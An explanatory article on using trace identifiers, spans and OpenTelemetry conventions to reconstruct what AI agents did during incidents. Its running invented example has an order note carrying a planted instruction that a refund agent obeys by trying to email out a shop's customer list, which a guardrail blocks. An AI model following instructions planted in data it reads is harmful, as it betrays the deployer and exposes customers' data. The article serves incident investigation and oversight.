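# Correlation identifiers and distributed tracing for attributing the actions of AI agents

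## What a trace is and what an investigator asks of it

Distributed tracing records how a single request passes through the programs that handle it. Each program writes a record of its share of the work, and every record carries the same correlation identifier, so someone can later find all the records for that request. Engineers built the method for large websites, mainly to find out why pages loaded slowly, and now also use it for AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. A tool call is the model's request to run a program, such as a search, a payment or a shell command. When an agent does something harmful, or a safeguard stops it, an investigator has to work out what instructions the agent had, what it did and what intervened.

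### A refund that went wrong

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's support chat for a refund on order 4471. The agent answering the chat looks up the order. Someone has put an instruction in the order's free-text note for any AI system that reads it to email out the shop's customer list. The agent continues with the refund. The model makes one tool call for 40 dollars and the payment service pays, but its reply comes too late. The program that carries out the tool call has stopped waiting and sends the same request again, so the customer gets 80 dollars. The agent then tries to email the customer list to an outside address, and a guardrail blocks the message. A guardrail is a check, outside the model, that compares content or tool calls with a policy. It is one kind of safety layer, which is any component that can block, change or hold an agent's input, output or action.

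Next morning the finance team has a payment it cannot explain and the security team has an alert about an email. Nobody yet knows that the two belong together. Whoever investigates will want to know five things:

1. What went into the model? Here, the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and the text of the order, note included.
2. What did the model produce? One request for a refund, one request to send an email, and whatever it wrote to the customer.
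3. What happened in the world? Two refunds and no email.
4. Which safety layer acted, and how? A guardrail blocked the email. Nothing intervened in the refunds.
5. On whose behalf was the agent working? The customer's, as far as the refund goes. For the email the answer is much less obvious.

Even a good record of the model's output does not cover most of this. The model requested one refund and the shop paid two. An investigator with only the model's output would find nothing wrong, and one with only the payment records would probably conclude that the model had requested two refunds. The attempted email appears in the model's output but left no mark on the outside world.

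None of these answers would have prevented anything. In *Traccia*, a paper about their own governance product, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) distinguish observability, which describes what a system did, from governance, which prescribes what it may do. The guardrail provided the governance, and an investigator needs a record that it did so.

### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Most of the vocabulary now comes from OpenTelemetry, the open standard and software for producing and sending such records. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or other component, not necessarily tied to any particular user's request. A single log record, such as a refusal or a permission decision, is an event. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of requests that fail. Metrics matter little for a single incident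 because one surplus refund of 40 dollars would not be noticeable in them.

Logs look more promising. These four lines come from three of the shop's systems:

```
14:03:07  orders     order 4471 read
14:03:09  payments   refund 40.00 USD, status 200
14:03:12  payments   refund 40.00 USD, status 200
14:03:15  guardrail  outgoing email blocked: customer data
```

(Status 200 is the web's standard code for success.) A reader who already knows what happened can recognize it in these entries, but the entries also fit other explanations. The two refunds could have gone to two customers who each returned a 40-dollar item. A warehouse program might have read order 4471. The blocked email might have come from another agent, or from an employee with a spreadsheet.

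Even the order of the lines is doubtful, because different machines' clocks disagree. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google's internal tracing system handled this. A program always sends a request before another program receives it, so the sender's timestamps limit when the receiver can have acted. But an investigator can only use this method if they already know which sent request matches which received one, and the four lines don't show that.

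One could try to infer the links statistically. Over thousands of orders, for example, a refund might usually follow a look-up by about two seconds. Sigelman and colleagues call such methods black-box schemes. They say these schemes are more portable, since nobody has to alter the programs, but need more data and are less precise. They may be good enough for studying average delays, but they are a poor choice for investigating these two particular refunds. Google chose to tag every record with a global identifier, which required changing programs so that they pass it on.

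Suppose, then, that all four lines carried the same identifier. The finance problem and the security alert would at once become one incident. What the investigator still could not tell is whether the model had asked for the refund once or twice, and the repair depends on the answer. For that the records need structure as well as a label. A span is the record of one timed operation, with a start, an end, a parent and descriptive attributes. A trace is the tree of spans that share one trace identifier and together describe one request. Simplified, the trace of the refund run looks like this:

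```
agent run
 ├─ model call
 ├─ tool call: look up order 4471
 ├─ model call
 ├─ tool call: refund order 4471
 │   ├─ payment request (reply too late)
 │   └─ payment request
 ├─ model call
 └─ tool call: send email (blocked by guardrail)
```

Both payment requests appear under a single tool call, so the model called the tool once and the program that carried out the call sent the request twice. If each request had appeared under its own tool call, the investigator would be examining the model's behaviour instead of the program's retry code.

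The spans form a single tree only if each component passes the trace identifier and the identifier of the current span to the next component. This pair, called the trace context, usually travels in a short request header. In April 2026, Red Hat described an IT help agent in which one chat message passes through a dispatcher, a request manager, an event router and the agent service before any tool runs. Without trace context, each of those services produces its own disconnected spans, so an engineer can see that the operations took place but not which ones triggered which others. A trace also covers only one request. If the customer writes again an hour later, a new trace begins, and connecting the two requires a conversation identifier, a value shared by all turns of the conversation.

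### From web search to agents

Spans and trace trees in this form go back to Dapper. A single web search at Google could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team, so an engineer who saw that searches were slow might not know which services had taken part. Research systems such as Magpie and X-Trace had already explored similar ideas, but Sigelman and colleagues could add more than two years of daily use. They estimated that Dapper covered nearly every production process at Google, though it kept only a sample of requests. They achieved this coverage by putting the tracing code into a few libraries that almost all Google programs shared. Few other organisations have such uniform software, and requests also pass through equipment that belongs to others. Google's *W3C Trace Context Specification* (2019) mentions managed services, load balancers and network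 hardware. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, therefore standardised the headers that carry trace context and made Trace Context a formal Recommendation in early 2020. In May 2019, two overlapping open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, had merged to form OpenTelemetry. Before that, according to OpenTelemetry, a company that changed its monitoring vendor had to replace one set of libraries in its code with another. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, gave it "graduated" status, its highest level of maturity, in May 2026. By then, more than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies had contributed, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026).

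The extension to AI began in 2024, when OpenTelemetry announced the GenAI semantic conventions, which are shared names for the facts that a record of a model call should contain, such as the model's settings and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It also announced a first software library for calls to OpenAI's models. In 2025 OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* reported a draft of the conventions for agents and work on the frameworks used to build agents. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, points out that proprietary names had again been tying companies to one vendor's tools. The conventions are still unsettled. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found them still in "Development" status in August, without an official release. Companies have not waited for a release. Smith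 (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its platform to the monitoring tools they already have. In November OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described tests in which agents write the tracing code for new frameworks, while engineers review the plan and the result.

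### Why agents are harder to trace

An engineer tracing an ordinary web service can usually read the source code to find out why a request took an odd path. In an agent, however, the model chooses the path during the run. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) argues that this undermines existing infrastructure, which assumes that services interact along routes their designers laid out and tested beforehand.

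The contrast seems a little overdrawn when it comes to the route itself. Google's engineers often didn't know which services a search would touch either, and Google built Dapper partly for that reason. The difference is that an agent's decision may leave no record. Once the model's input and output are gone, no program code explains why a support agent followed a refund with a bulk email. Running the agent again may not help, because, as Steinder and Franke stress, identical inputs can produce a different sequence of steps each time. The record therefore has to include what the model read and wrote. To protect privacy, Dapper stored the names of the procedures that programs called but not the data that passed between them, unless a developer chose to add some.

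Success codes can also mislead an investigator. Monitoring tools generally treat a service that returns status 200 as healthy. Both refunds correctly returned 200, since the payment service did exactly what each request specified. The blocked email, however, may well appear as an error. A dashboard that shows failures in red would then flag the only step where a safeguard worked and show the double payment in green.

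A failure can also surface long after its origin, which Steinder and Franke call "temporal displacement". In their example, an out-of-date memory record at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. The example is an illustration in a position paper, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The refund run shows the same pattern. An investigator who starts from the blocked email and looks at the previous action finds an unrelated refund, because the note that led to the email came earlier. If the agent had saved the note to long-term memory, it could have read the note and acted on it weeks apart, in separate traces.

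According to the same paper, the proper unit of observation for agents is undefined. A single model call is too small, a whole run is expensive to record, and learning what the agent tends to do would take many repeated runs, which nobody has in production. This is a problem for people who monitor quality, but less of one for an investigator, who has a particular incident to explain and wants the whole run, whatever it costs to store.

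### Component, cause and person

"Attribution" can mean finding out which component acted, what caused it to act, or who is responsible. Traces are far more useful for the first than for the other two.

A span carries the name of the program that did the work, so an investigator can often identify the component responsible by reading the span. For the double refund, the component is the program that carries out tool calls. But Sigelman and colleagues found that when a program saved up several requests and handled them together, Dapper attributed the whole batch to only one of them.

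Attributing an action to a cause requires more. Dapper's designers reported that it was effective at finding which part of a system was slow, but not always sufficient for finding out why. A request might be slow only because other requests were ahead of it in a queue, and those requests had their own traces. Agents add another difficulty. The link between a span and its parent, which Sigelman and colleagues describe as causal, means only that one operation started another. In the refund run, the order look-up and the attempted email are both children of the agent run, and no line in the tree connects them. The claim that the note caused the email means that the agent would not have tried to send it without the note. The evidence for that has to come from the text that the model read, or from removing the note and running the agent again many times, since one run proves little.

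Traces are even less able to identify the person responsible. Dapper was designed to record all the work done "on behalf of a given initiator", typically a user's request. By that rule, the customer who wanted 40 dollars back initiated the attempt to email out the customer list. That is an accurate record, but it would be absurd to blame the customer. Better candidates include whoever wrote the note and the engineer who let a program resend a payment without checking whether the first had gone through. Another is the shop, which is the deployer, the organisation that builds or operates the agent, and which gave a refund agent access to the customer list. The provider, the company that runs the model, is also a candidate because it supplied a model that followed a stranger's instruction. Steinder and Franke say that businesses need agents' actions to be attributable, and they propose that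 an agent's identity should include its goal, model and tools as well as the account it runs under. With such records, an investigator could tell which agent acted and in what configuration. Deciding which person was responsible would still depend on who had agreed to what and who had a duty to check.

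## How identifiers are made and passed along

For web requests, the trace context travels in a header called `traceparent`. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines the header and gives this example:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

Hyphens separate the four fields, and each digit is hexadecimal, worth four bits. The first field, `00`, is the format version. The next 32 characters (16 bytes) are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole trace. The 16 characters after that (8 bytes) identify the span sending the request. W3C calls this field the parent identifier because that span will be the parent of any span the receiver opens. The last two characters hold eight on/off flags, and the 2021 standard uses only one of them. Here it is on, which means the sender may have recorded its part of the trace. The receiver can take that as a hint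 to record its own part, but doesn't have to.

A program that receives the header checks it and continues the trace. IBM's gateway for AI tools, for example, reads the two identifiers, creates a new span as a child of the caller's and keeps the context with the request. When the program calls something else, it sends the same trace identifier and puts its own span's identifier in the parent field. If the header is missing or malformed, the program generates a new trace identifier. Under W3C's rules, even one capital letter in an identifier makes it invalid. The request can still go through, so a developer may not notice that one trace has become two.

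Two optional headers can accompany `traceparent`. `tracestate` holds up to 32 entries of product-specific tracing data about the request, and `baggage` carries any other named values. W3C forbids personal information in `traceparent` and `tracestate`. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for agents that run on Kubernetes, would use `baggage` to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority.

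### The chance of a collision

No authority assigns trace identifiers. Whichever program starts a trace normally draws a random number and relies on nobody else drawing the same one. Sixteen bytes allow 2^128 values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A trillion traces (n = 10^12) form about n²/2 pairs, and any given pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^128. The chance of at least one match is therefore about

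```
(n² / 2) / 2^128  =  10^24 / 2^129  ≈  1.5 × 10^-15
```

or 1 in 680 trillion. An investigator can ignore it.

That result needs all 128 bits to be random, and some systems use fewer. A draft second version of the standard adds a flag for random identifiers, but the flag guarantees only 56 random bits. The monitoring company Datadog historically used 64-bit identifiers, according to its *Trace IDs*. With 64 random bits, the same calculation gives about 27,000 matching pairs among a trillion traces, and with 56 bits about 7 million. But an investigator cares whether the one trace being examined shares its identifier with another, and the chance of that is about 1 in 18 million with 64 bits and 1 in 72,000 with 56. Even then, the stray spans would probably come from a different day or an unrelated program and be easy to spot.

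When a system that uses 8-byte identifiers sits in the middle of a chain, W3C advises it to keep the right-hand half of the identifier it receives and fill the left half with zeros when it sends a full-length one. `234a5bcd543ef3fa53ce929d0e0e4736` can then come out as `000000000000000053ce929d0e0e4736`, and a search for the original misses everything after that point. A search for the last 16 characters finds both versions. Randomness also doesn't prevent someone from deliberately copying another trace's identifier.

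### Following the refund run

Suppose the shop built its support agent with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit that runs the same program as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Suppose also that the shop has turned on tracing, which is off by default.

Many chat windows keep one connection open for the whole chat. The browser sends headers only when it opens that connection, so a `traceparent` header there would put every message into one trace. OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context* describes how the OpenClaw agent avoids this. The client attaches a separate `traceparent` to each request it sends over the connection, and the receiving gateway continues that trace.

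The shop's web application opens a span for the customer's message and starts the agent as a separate process on the same machine. No web request passes between the two, so there is no header to carry the context. Anthropic explains that the SDK puts the context into an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. The variable, `TRACEPARENT`, holds the same four fields. The agent reads it and makes its own top span a child of the application's span.

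For each model call, the agent sends Anthropic's servers a web request with a `traceparent` header that identifies the call's span. The reply includes a `traceresponse` header, which the agent stores. Anthropic says the two headers together connect the agent's spans to the server-side trace. The shop presumably can't open that trace, but it could quote the identifier when asking Anthropic for help.

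When the agent looks up order 4471 by running a script, the script gets its own `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the span for that tool's execution. Any spans the script creates appear beneath that span. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes how the parent program usually copies its environment, writes the context into the copy and starts the child with it. Using a separate copy for each child prevents two scripts that start together from getting each other's context. The script still has to read the variable, and it needs a setting that specifies where to send its spans. Claude Code does not pass that setting on, so a script can inherit the right identifier and still leave no record.

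The refund tool runs on a remote server, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Claude Code puts a `traceparent` header on the web request, as it does for model calls. But MCP messages can also pass between two programs on one machine, without headers, so MCP libraries can also put the trace context inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. Several libraries already did this when Model Context Protocol (2026) added the key names to the standard. According to that document, traces would have broken if some libraries had used `traceparent` and others `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* proposed the same field for the Agent Client Protocol, which client programs use to communicate with agents.

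Agreed names help only if the server reads them. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds the context to outgoing tool calls and can extract it on the server. With older versions of the official `mcp` package, it has to patch the package's private code to do this. The official Ruby library passes the keys through unchanged and, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, doesn't depend on OpenTelemetry, so the server's author has to connect the values to a tracing system. Langfuse, which makes a tracing product, says MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default. If an investigator opens the shop's trace and finds nothing beneath the refund call, the server may well have handled the call and recorded its work under another identifier.

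In this run the server does pick up the context, and it sends the payment request twice. Each attempt is a separate operation, so under W3C's rules each carries a different parent identifier but the same trace identifier. The payment service's records then show two requests from one trace. This would not have stopped the second refund, because W3C intends the header only for correlating records. To refuse duplicates, a payment service needs a separate identifier for the payment itself.

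Suppose the support agent had delegated the email to a sub-agent, a second agent started for a particular task. Claude Code places the sub-agent's spans under the tool call that started it, so the delegation appears in one trace. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes the same arrangement for Docker's agent software.

Agents that run as separate services exchange messages instead, and each message has to carry the context. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes the context into the message when one agent sends it and restores the context when the other receives it. The tool can also record identifiers for the message and for the route between the two agents, along with a fingerprint of the content. An investigator could compare the fingerprints from each side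 to check that the second agent received what the first one sent.

### Queues, parent links and span links

Suppose the payment service reports each refund to the accounts department through a message queue, which holds messages until another program collects them. Overnight, an accounts program collects several hundred messages at once and enters the refunds in the ledger. A span can have only one parent, so the parent link can connect this operation to only one of its several hundred origins.

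OpenTelemetry handles this with span links, which Google Cloud defines as pointers from one span to another in the same trace or a different one. A span can have many links. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans*, the sender should attach its context to each message, and the span that processes the messages should link to the context of each one. The ledger span therefore belongs to the accounts program's own trace and links to both refunds and the rest of the night's messages.

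Links are the default even for a message that arrives alone, because the receiving program's span may already have a parent, as when a queue delivers messages by web request. OpenTelemetry lets libraries use the message's context as the parent when there is only one message, and asks them to document whether they do. The same queue can therefore produce one trace at one company and two at another.

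Parent links connect spans into a trace's tree, while a span link points to a span outside that tree. Only the later span stores the span link, so what an investigator sees depends on where they start. Starting from the ledger, the finance team can follow the links to the two refunds and see that both belong to one trace. Someone who starts from the refund run won't see the ledger entry unless the tracing product can also search for links that point to a given span.

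### Which identifier answers which question

Investigators also need to look at units smaller or larger than a trace, such as single tool calls and whole conversations. For that, Claude Code attaches a range of other identifiers to its events:

| Identifier | What shares it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| `request_id` | One API request to the model and its response | Which model response contained this tool call? |
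| `tool_use_id` | The permission decision and the result of one tool call | Did the call go ahead, and did it succeed? |
| `prompt.id` | Everything from one prompt until the next | What did this message set off? |
| `session.id` | The turns of one conversation | What happened earlier in the conversation? |
| `workflow.run_id` | All the agents in one scripted workflow | What did the whole job involve? |
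| `agent_id` | The events of one sub-agent | Which sub-agent did this? |
| `parent_agent_id` | The sub-agents that one agent started or last resumed | Which agent set it to work? |

In the refund run, the customer's message produces one `prompt.id`. Each of the three model calls has its own `request_id`, and each of the three tool calls has its own `tool_use_id`. Both payments trace back to the same `tool_use_id`. The email event carries the `request_id` of the model response that contained the call, so the security team can go directly from the blocked email to that response.

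Some identifiers are easy to misinterpret from their names alone. Anthropic logs a prompt even for turns that Claude Code starts on its own, so a `prompt.id` doesn't prove that a person typed anything. The `session.id` changes when a user clears the conversation but can stay the same when someone resumes an old one. The `parent_agent_id` may identify the agent that last resumed a sub-agent instead of the one that first gave it the task.

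The provider supplies the `request_id`, so a model request that times out may never get one. Claude Code therefore also creates a `client_request_id` and sends it with the request. Similarly, when the payment service's reply came too late, the shop's refund program would have needed an identifier it had created itself to check whether the first payment had gone through.

If a sub-agent had tried to send the email, its events would have carried an `agent_id` but no `parent_agent_id`, because Claude Code omits that field when the parent is the main agent. Events from a sub-agent one level further down would have carried both. An investigator can look up each parent in turn to reconstruct who delegated to whom from the events, without needing traces. Events from Claude Code versions before 2.1.310 lack both fields.

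When a script starts several agents, those agents and any they start share a `workflow.run_id`, so one search returns the API requests and tool results of the whole run. The investigator still needs the agent identifiers to establish the order of delegation, and timestamps and sequence numbers to put the events in order.

### Where the chain breaks

Some proxies, the intermediate servers that relay a company's traffic, reject requests with headers they don't recognise. By default, Claude Code therefore sends `traceparent` only when its configured address for model requests is Anthropic's own. The same condition applies to the header on web requests to MCP servers and to the `TRACEPARENT` variable for scripts, so a company that routes its model calls through a proxy loses the context in all three places, even if the proxy handles only the model calls. An engineer can restore it by setting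 `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`. Anthropic also says that Claude Code does not send the header to third-party providers. In both cases the agent's own spans still form a tree, but that tree does not extend beyond the agent.

Other breaks come from services that start a new trace on purpose. W3C permits this for privacy, since an outside company could use a shared identifier to link several requests. But it asks tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. An outside payment company might reasonably restart every trace it receives. The shop would then see that it sent two requests but would have to ask the company what happened to them.

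Software for collecting traces can also miss a hop. LangChain's integration for Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts, records only the top level of a session because sub-agents' events arrive in a separate stream that the integration does not yet read. A record can also be lost after its identifier has been passed along. The Agent SDK sends its spans in batches, every five seconds by default, and any unsent spans are lost if the process is killed. A script's spans may then survive with a parent identifier that matches nothing in the store.

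An inherited value can do more damage than a missing link because it can attach work to the wrong trace, whereas a missing link leaves a visible gap. Suppose an engineer tests the support agent in a container, a packaged environment for running programs, and leaves a `TRACEPARENT` value in its settings. Every conversation that starts from those settings could then join the same trace, and an investigator might read one customer's refund as part of another customer's request. Claude Code ignores the variable in interactive sessions to prevent such accidents, but it has to accept it when another program starts the agent, since that is how the shop's application passes on its context. If a developer has set the variable by hand, the SDK does not replace it. When several unrelated customers appear under one trace identifier, there is good reason to suspect an inherited value.

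### Carrying a second identifier

The AWS security guidance for agents, in *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions*, lists two common mistakes: creating a new trace identifier at each agent boundary, and tracing direct calls but not queues. It recommends carrying two identifiers. The tracing system creates the trace identifier and uses it to build the tree. The application creates the other, which AWS calls the correlation ID, and passes it along unchanged even where the tracing system begins a new trace. Developers should include both in every message between agents and, for queues, in the message's attributes.

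The advice is sound, although AWS offers no figures on how often traces break or how much a second identifier helps. To follow it, the shop would create a value when the customer's message arrives and copy it into the refund request, the queue message and the ledger entry. The order number would be a poor substitute, because a later chat about order 4471 would share it. The shop's own code would do the copying, so the value wouldn't depend on tracing software, but a developer could forget to pass it on. If only the correlation ID survives, the investigator can gather the records but has lost the parent links between them.

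*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system of six agents that help engineers monitor IT systems, for instance by writing data queries and drawing charts. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log, so anyone following a request from one agent to another has to join the logs afterwards. Siddharth and colleagues say that passing trace context in the messages between agents would allow requests to be followed directly. This would not cover the sixth agent, which generates data schemas and is missing from their list of agents that keep such a log.

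## What each step of an agent run records

Once identifiers have brought a run's spans together, an investigator's progress depends on what each span contains. Under OpenTelemetry's GenAI semantic conventions, a span's name begins with the operation: `invoke_agent` for an agent's run, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The refund run would look roughly like this, with the program that creates each span on the right:

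```
POST /chat                              web application
 └─ invoke_agent refund-support         agent
     ├─ chat example-model              agent
     ├─ execute_tool look_up_order      agent
     ├─ chat example-model              agent
     ├─ execute_tool issue_refund       agent
     │   ├─ POST /refunds (timeout)     refund tool's server
     │   └─ POST /refunds               refund tool's server
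     ├─ chat example-model              agent
     └─ execute_tool send_email         agent
        (blocked by guardrail)
```

(The tree leaves out the spans for the connection between the agent and the refund tool's server.) The second payment request succeeded, so the refund tool call as a whole ended without an error. Someone who looks only at the agent's own spans will see three model calls and a successful refund, but not the timeout, which is recorded one level further down.

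The tree would look different if the shop's program searched the refund policy before the first model call and the agent delegated the email to a sub-agent:

```
invoke_agent refund-support
 ├─ retrieval refund-policy
 ├─ (model calls, look-up and refund as before)
 └─ execute_tool delegate
     └─ invoke_agent mail-writer
         ├─ chat example-model
         └─ execute_tool send_email (blocked by guardrail)
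```

The search adds a new kind of span, `retrieval`. A sub-agent gets a second `invoke_agent` span rather than a span type of its own, and the nesting of the spans shows which agent requested the email.

### The attributes of each span

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each attribute a requirement level. A model call's span must include the operation and the provider. For a tool call's span, only the operation is required, and the tool's name is recommended. Most other attributes depend on whether the tracing code can obtain the value. Attributes likely to contain customers' text are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if someone turns them on.

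| Span | Usual attributes, where available | Opt-in attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model; token counts | Instructions, messages, list of tools |
| `chat` | Provider; requested model and responding model; response identifier; conversation identifier; settings; reason the model stopped; token counts | Instructions, messages, list of tools |
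| `execute_tool` | Tool name, type and description; tool call identifier | Arguments, result |
| `retrieval` | Identifier of the data source; provider | Search query, documents found |

With the default settings, someone investigating the refund run would see one call to `issue_refund` and one to `send_email`. The order number, the amount and the outside email address would be missing because they are tool arguments. The order note would also be missing, so there would be no record of what went into the model.

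If the shop had opted in, the note would appear both as the result of `look_up_order` and in the input messages of the next two model calls. These records can differ because a framework may shorten a tool's result before passing it to the model, and only the input messages contain what the model received. A tool call's arguments also appear in two places. The model's output messages hold the arguments it wrote, and the tool span holds the ones the program used. If the model had written 40 dollars and the program had sent 400, an investigator could find the discrepancy by comparing the two.

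Retrieval spans record less. Each entry in the opt-in list of documents should have an identifier and a relevance score, but the document's text is optional. If someone had planted the instruction in a policy document instead of an order note, the investigator might have to fetch the document by its identifier, and someone could have edited it since the run.

Model calls have separate attributes for the requested model and the responding model because a general name can stand for a particular release. In OpenTelemetry's example, `gpt-4-0613` answers a request for `gpt-4`. The provider attribute is less dependable because several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a tracing library may record `openai` for a call that went to another company. OpenTelemetry suggests using the model names and the server address to identify the actual system.

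Tracing libraries should fill in the conversation identifier when a framework or provider manages the chat history. If the shop keeps its chats in its own database, its developers have to add the identifier themselves. The agent's version helps only if someone updates it whenever they edit the agent's instructions.

Those instructions may be in another trace. Some companies create an agent once on a remote service and then invoke it many times. The conventions have a `create_agent` span for the creation step, with the standing instructions as an opt-in attribute. If the shop created an agent in March and it misbehaved in October, the investigator would need to look up the traces from both months.

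Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that token counts from different sources don't mean the same thing and advises developers to normalise them before they reach a cost dashboard. Caching is one reason counts differ. Suppose a model call uses 6,000 input tokens, 5,000 of which the provider has cached from an earlier call. OpenTelemetry's rule is to record 6,000 as the input and 5,000 as the part read from the cache. A library that copies a provider's figure for uncached tokens would record 1,000 as the input. `invoke_agent` spans can also have token counts, and if they hold the total for the run, anyone who adds up every span in the trace counts each token twice.

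Consistent token counts can still be of some use to an investigator. If nobody recorded the messages, a jump in input tokens after the order look-up would suggest that the look-up had returned a lot of text.

### Client spans, internal spans and duplicates

Each span has a kind. A client span describes a request that a program sent outside its own process, and an internal span describes work within the process. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defined a single `invoke_agent` span that could be of either kind. A later version defines the client and internal forms separately, a change that Greptime (2026) dates to version 1.41.

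The client form is for remote services such as AWS's Bedrock Agents. The caller sends a request and receives an answer, and its span can include the service's address. The internal form is for frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, which run the agent inside the caller's own program, so the span has no server address. The refund agent fits the internal form, but Anthropic explains that the Agent SDK starts Claude Code as a child process and that Claude Code creates the spans. The tracing code is therefore not in the shop's own program.

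The distinction between client and internal spans helps an investigator interpret gaps. If a client span has no child spans, the remote service probably did not share a record of its steps. An internal span without child spans is more suspicious, since the program that created it also ran the agent and could have recorded each step.

A caller and a remote agent service might each export an `invoke_agent` span for the same run. Both spans are legitimate, and the service's span nests under the caller's if the caller passed on its trace context, but a dashboard that counts `invoke_agent` spans will show two runs. Groves describes a less legitimate kind of duplicate. Many developers add tracing to a framework with an outside library, called a wrapper, and some frameworks have since begun to create their own spans. A developer who keeps the wrapper can then get every span twice.

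In the refund run, that could put two `execute_tool issue_refund` spans in the trace. An investigator who also found two payments in the bank records would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model had generated two refund calls. The tool call identifier would show that it had generated only one, because both spans would have the same identifier. OpenTelemetry recommends recording this identifier where it is available, but does not require it.

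The opposite failure occurs when neither side records a step. OpenTelemetry asks developers of GenAI tracing libraries to cover tool calls unless another library does so reliably. It also encourages application developers to write spans for tools their own code runs. Each group can easily assume the other has done it. Without a span for the refund tool call, both payment requests would attach directly to the agent's run, and the investigator could no longer tell from the tree whether they came from one tool call or two. Groves found a similar problem in OpenLIT, a tracing library that recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving each its own child span.

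If the `invoke_agent` span is missing, the model and tool calls appear directly under the web request. The trace still shows the order of events, but it may not include the agent's name and version, so a company that runs several agents would have to work out which one made the calls.

### Where the message text goes

Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, tracing libraries should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless a developer opts in, because the text is often long and sensitive. A developer who opts in can record the text on the span, in an event or in separate storage.

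Recording the text on the span is easiest for an investigator, who can open the model call and read the model's input there, but everyone else with access to the traces can read it too. OpenTelemetry considers this option best suited to settings such as testing before release, where volumes are manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the trace store meets them.

Volume is a problem because models have no memory between calls, so an agent typically sends the whole history each time. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the first call's input contains one portion, the second contains two, and so on. Over n calls, the recorded inputs add up to

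```
1 + 2 + ... + n  =  n(n + 1) / 2 portions
```

The three calls of the refund run add up to 6 portions, but a run of 50 calls adds up to 1,275. Monitoring products limit the size of an attribute, and OpenTelemetry lets libraries truncate messages to fit. Truncation could remove a planted instruction at the end of a long note.

An event, which is a separate log record, can hold the same content. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* allows libraries to capture inputs and responses this way, although according to an older version of the page, some programming languages don't support events yet. Events must store messages in structured form, with separate fields for the sender's role, the text and any tool call, whereas spans in some languages can store only one long string. Separate fields make it easier to search for, say, every tool result that contains an email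 address.

For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message text separately and putting a reference to it on the span. The shop could then let engineers see the traces while allowing only a few investigators to open the customers' messages. A tracing library can support this with a hook, a piece of the developer's own code that the library runs for each model call. The hook receives the span and the messages and can upload the text, alter it, or both. Libraries should run the hook even for spans that sampling will discard, so the text of a conversation may survive even if its trace is discarded. OpenTelemetry has not yet agreed on a common way to write the reference, which its page marks "TODO", so an outside investigator would need the shop to explain its own scheme.

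Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, also suggests storing large content externally. It suggests filtering sensitive content in the Collector, an OpenTelemetry program that receives and forwards records, before the spans reach Honeycomb.

Before version 1.37, which Groves dates to mid-2025, the conventions used one event for each message. OpenTelemetry's changelog calls the replacement a revamp of how libraries record chat history. The refund run illustrates the drawback of the old method. The first model call has two input messages, the shop's instructions and the customer's request. The second has four, because the model's look-up request and the result have joined the history, and the third has six. With one output each, the three calls produce 15 events:

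```
(2 + 1) + (4 + 1) + (6 + 1)  =  15
```

To learn what the model had read before it tried to send the email, an investigator would have had to pick out the six input events for the third call and put them in order. If one had been missing, the rest could still have looked like a complete conversation. The newer conventions keep each call's input messages in one attribute, in the order the program sent them.

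### Whether the conventions are stable

*OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Shah, 2026) reported on 22 June that OpenTelemetry's GenAI group had stabilised the conventions that month. A stable release would matter to anyone who keeps records for years, because developers could expect attribute names to stay the same.

OpenTelemetry's own pages contradict the report. OpenTelemetry labels the documents, the GenAI spans and nearly all the attributes in them "Development". The exceptions are a few general attributes, such as the error type, that other conventions share. OpenTelemetry also promises to add a stable version to its migration instructions before it marks the conventions stable, and it hasn't added one yet.

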